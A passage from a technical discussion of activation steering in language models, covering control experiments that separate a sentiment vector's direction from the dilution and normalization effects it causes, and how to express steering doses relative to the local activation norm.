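| Sentiment vector, original norm restored | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Sentiment vector, normalization scale frozen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Normalized input multiplied by 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 10 |

A random vector of equal length dilutes the other features as much as the sentiment vector does, so any difference between the two runs comes from the vectors' directions. But that difference may not be specific to sentiment, because later blocks may respond less to random directions than to those along which activations normally vary. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the cosine with s fixed and rotated the rest of the vector by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated it toward random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they rotated it toward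 the directions along which activations vary most. The difference between the activations of two unrelated texts would therefore be a stricter control than a random vector.

The control direction for projection needs the same cosine with the stream vector as s. A random direction doesn't work because, in a stream 4,096 numbers wide, its cosine with the stream vector is typically about 0.016, so removing it enlarges the other features by only 0.01%.

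Restoring the original norm tests whether the vector's total length affects later layers. If behavior stays the same after the norm is restored, the length probably didn't cause it. This control can't rule out dilution, which is the same whether or not the norm is restored. Restoring the norm also shortens the other features in the stream, so a change in behavior could come from their lower weight relative to what later layers write.

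Freezing the normalization scale at its value from the unedited run removes the dilution and isolates the sentiment vector's direct contribution. But the next block then receives an input 41% longer than usual, and neurons and attention heads may respond abnormally to it. The experimenter also has to decide which scales to freeze. If they freeze only the next one, dilution returns at the following block. Freezing all of them also suppresses changes in scale that later blocks cause by responding to the edit.

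The reverse test leaves the stream unchanged and multiplies the normalized input by 0.71, which reproduces the dilution without the sentiment vector. Suppose a steered model writes more cheerfully but also gives vaguer answers. If shrinking the input alone makes the answers equally vague, dilution is enough to explain the vagueness. However, the shrunken input is itself unusual, which could cause some of the vagueness.

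Comparing layers, tokens or models also requires stating doses relative to the local norm. Setting α to half of each token's norm turns every vector perpendicular to s by about 27 degrees, whatever its length. For other vectors, the cosine before and after the edit describes the dose better.

A relative dose removes differences that come only from the norm, but rotations by the same angle can still have different effects, because an early edit passes through more blocks than a late one and blocks differ in how strongly they respond to s. A relative dose also rotates the first token's activation as far as any other token's, whereas a fixed vector does not. Researchers who switch to relative doses should therefore report results with and without an edit to the first token.
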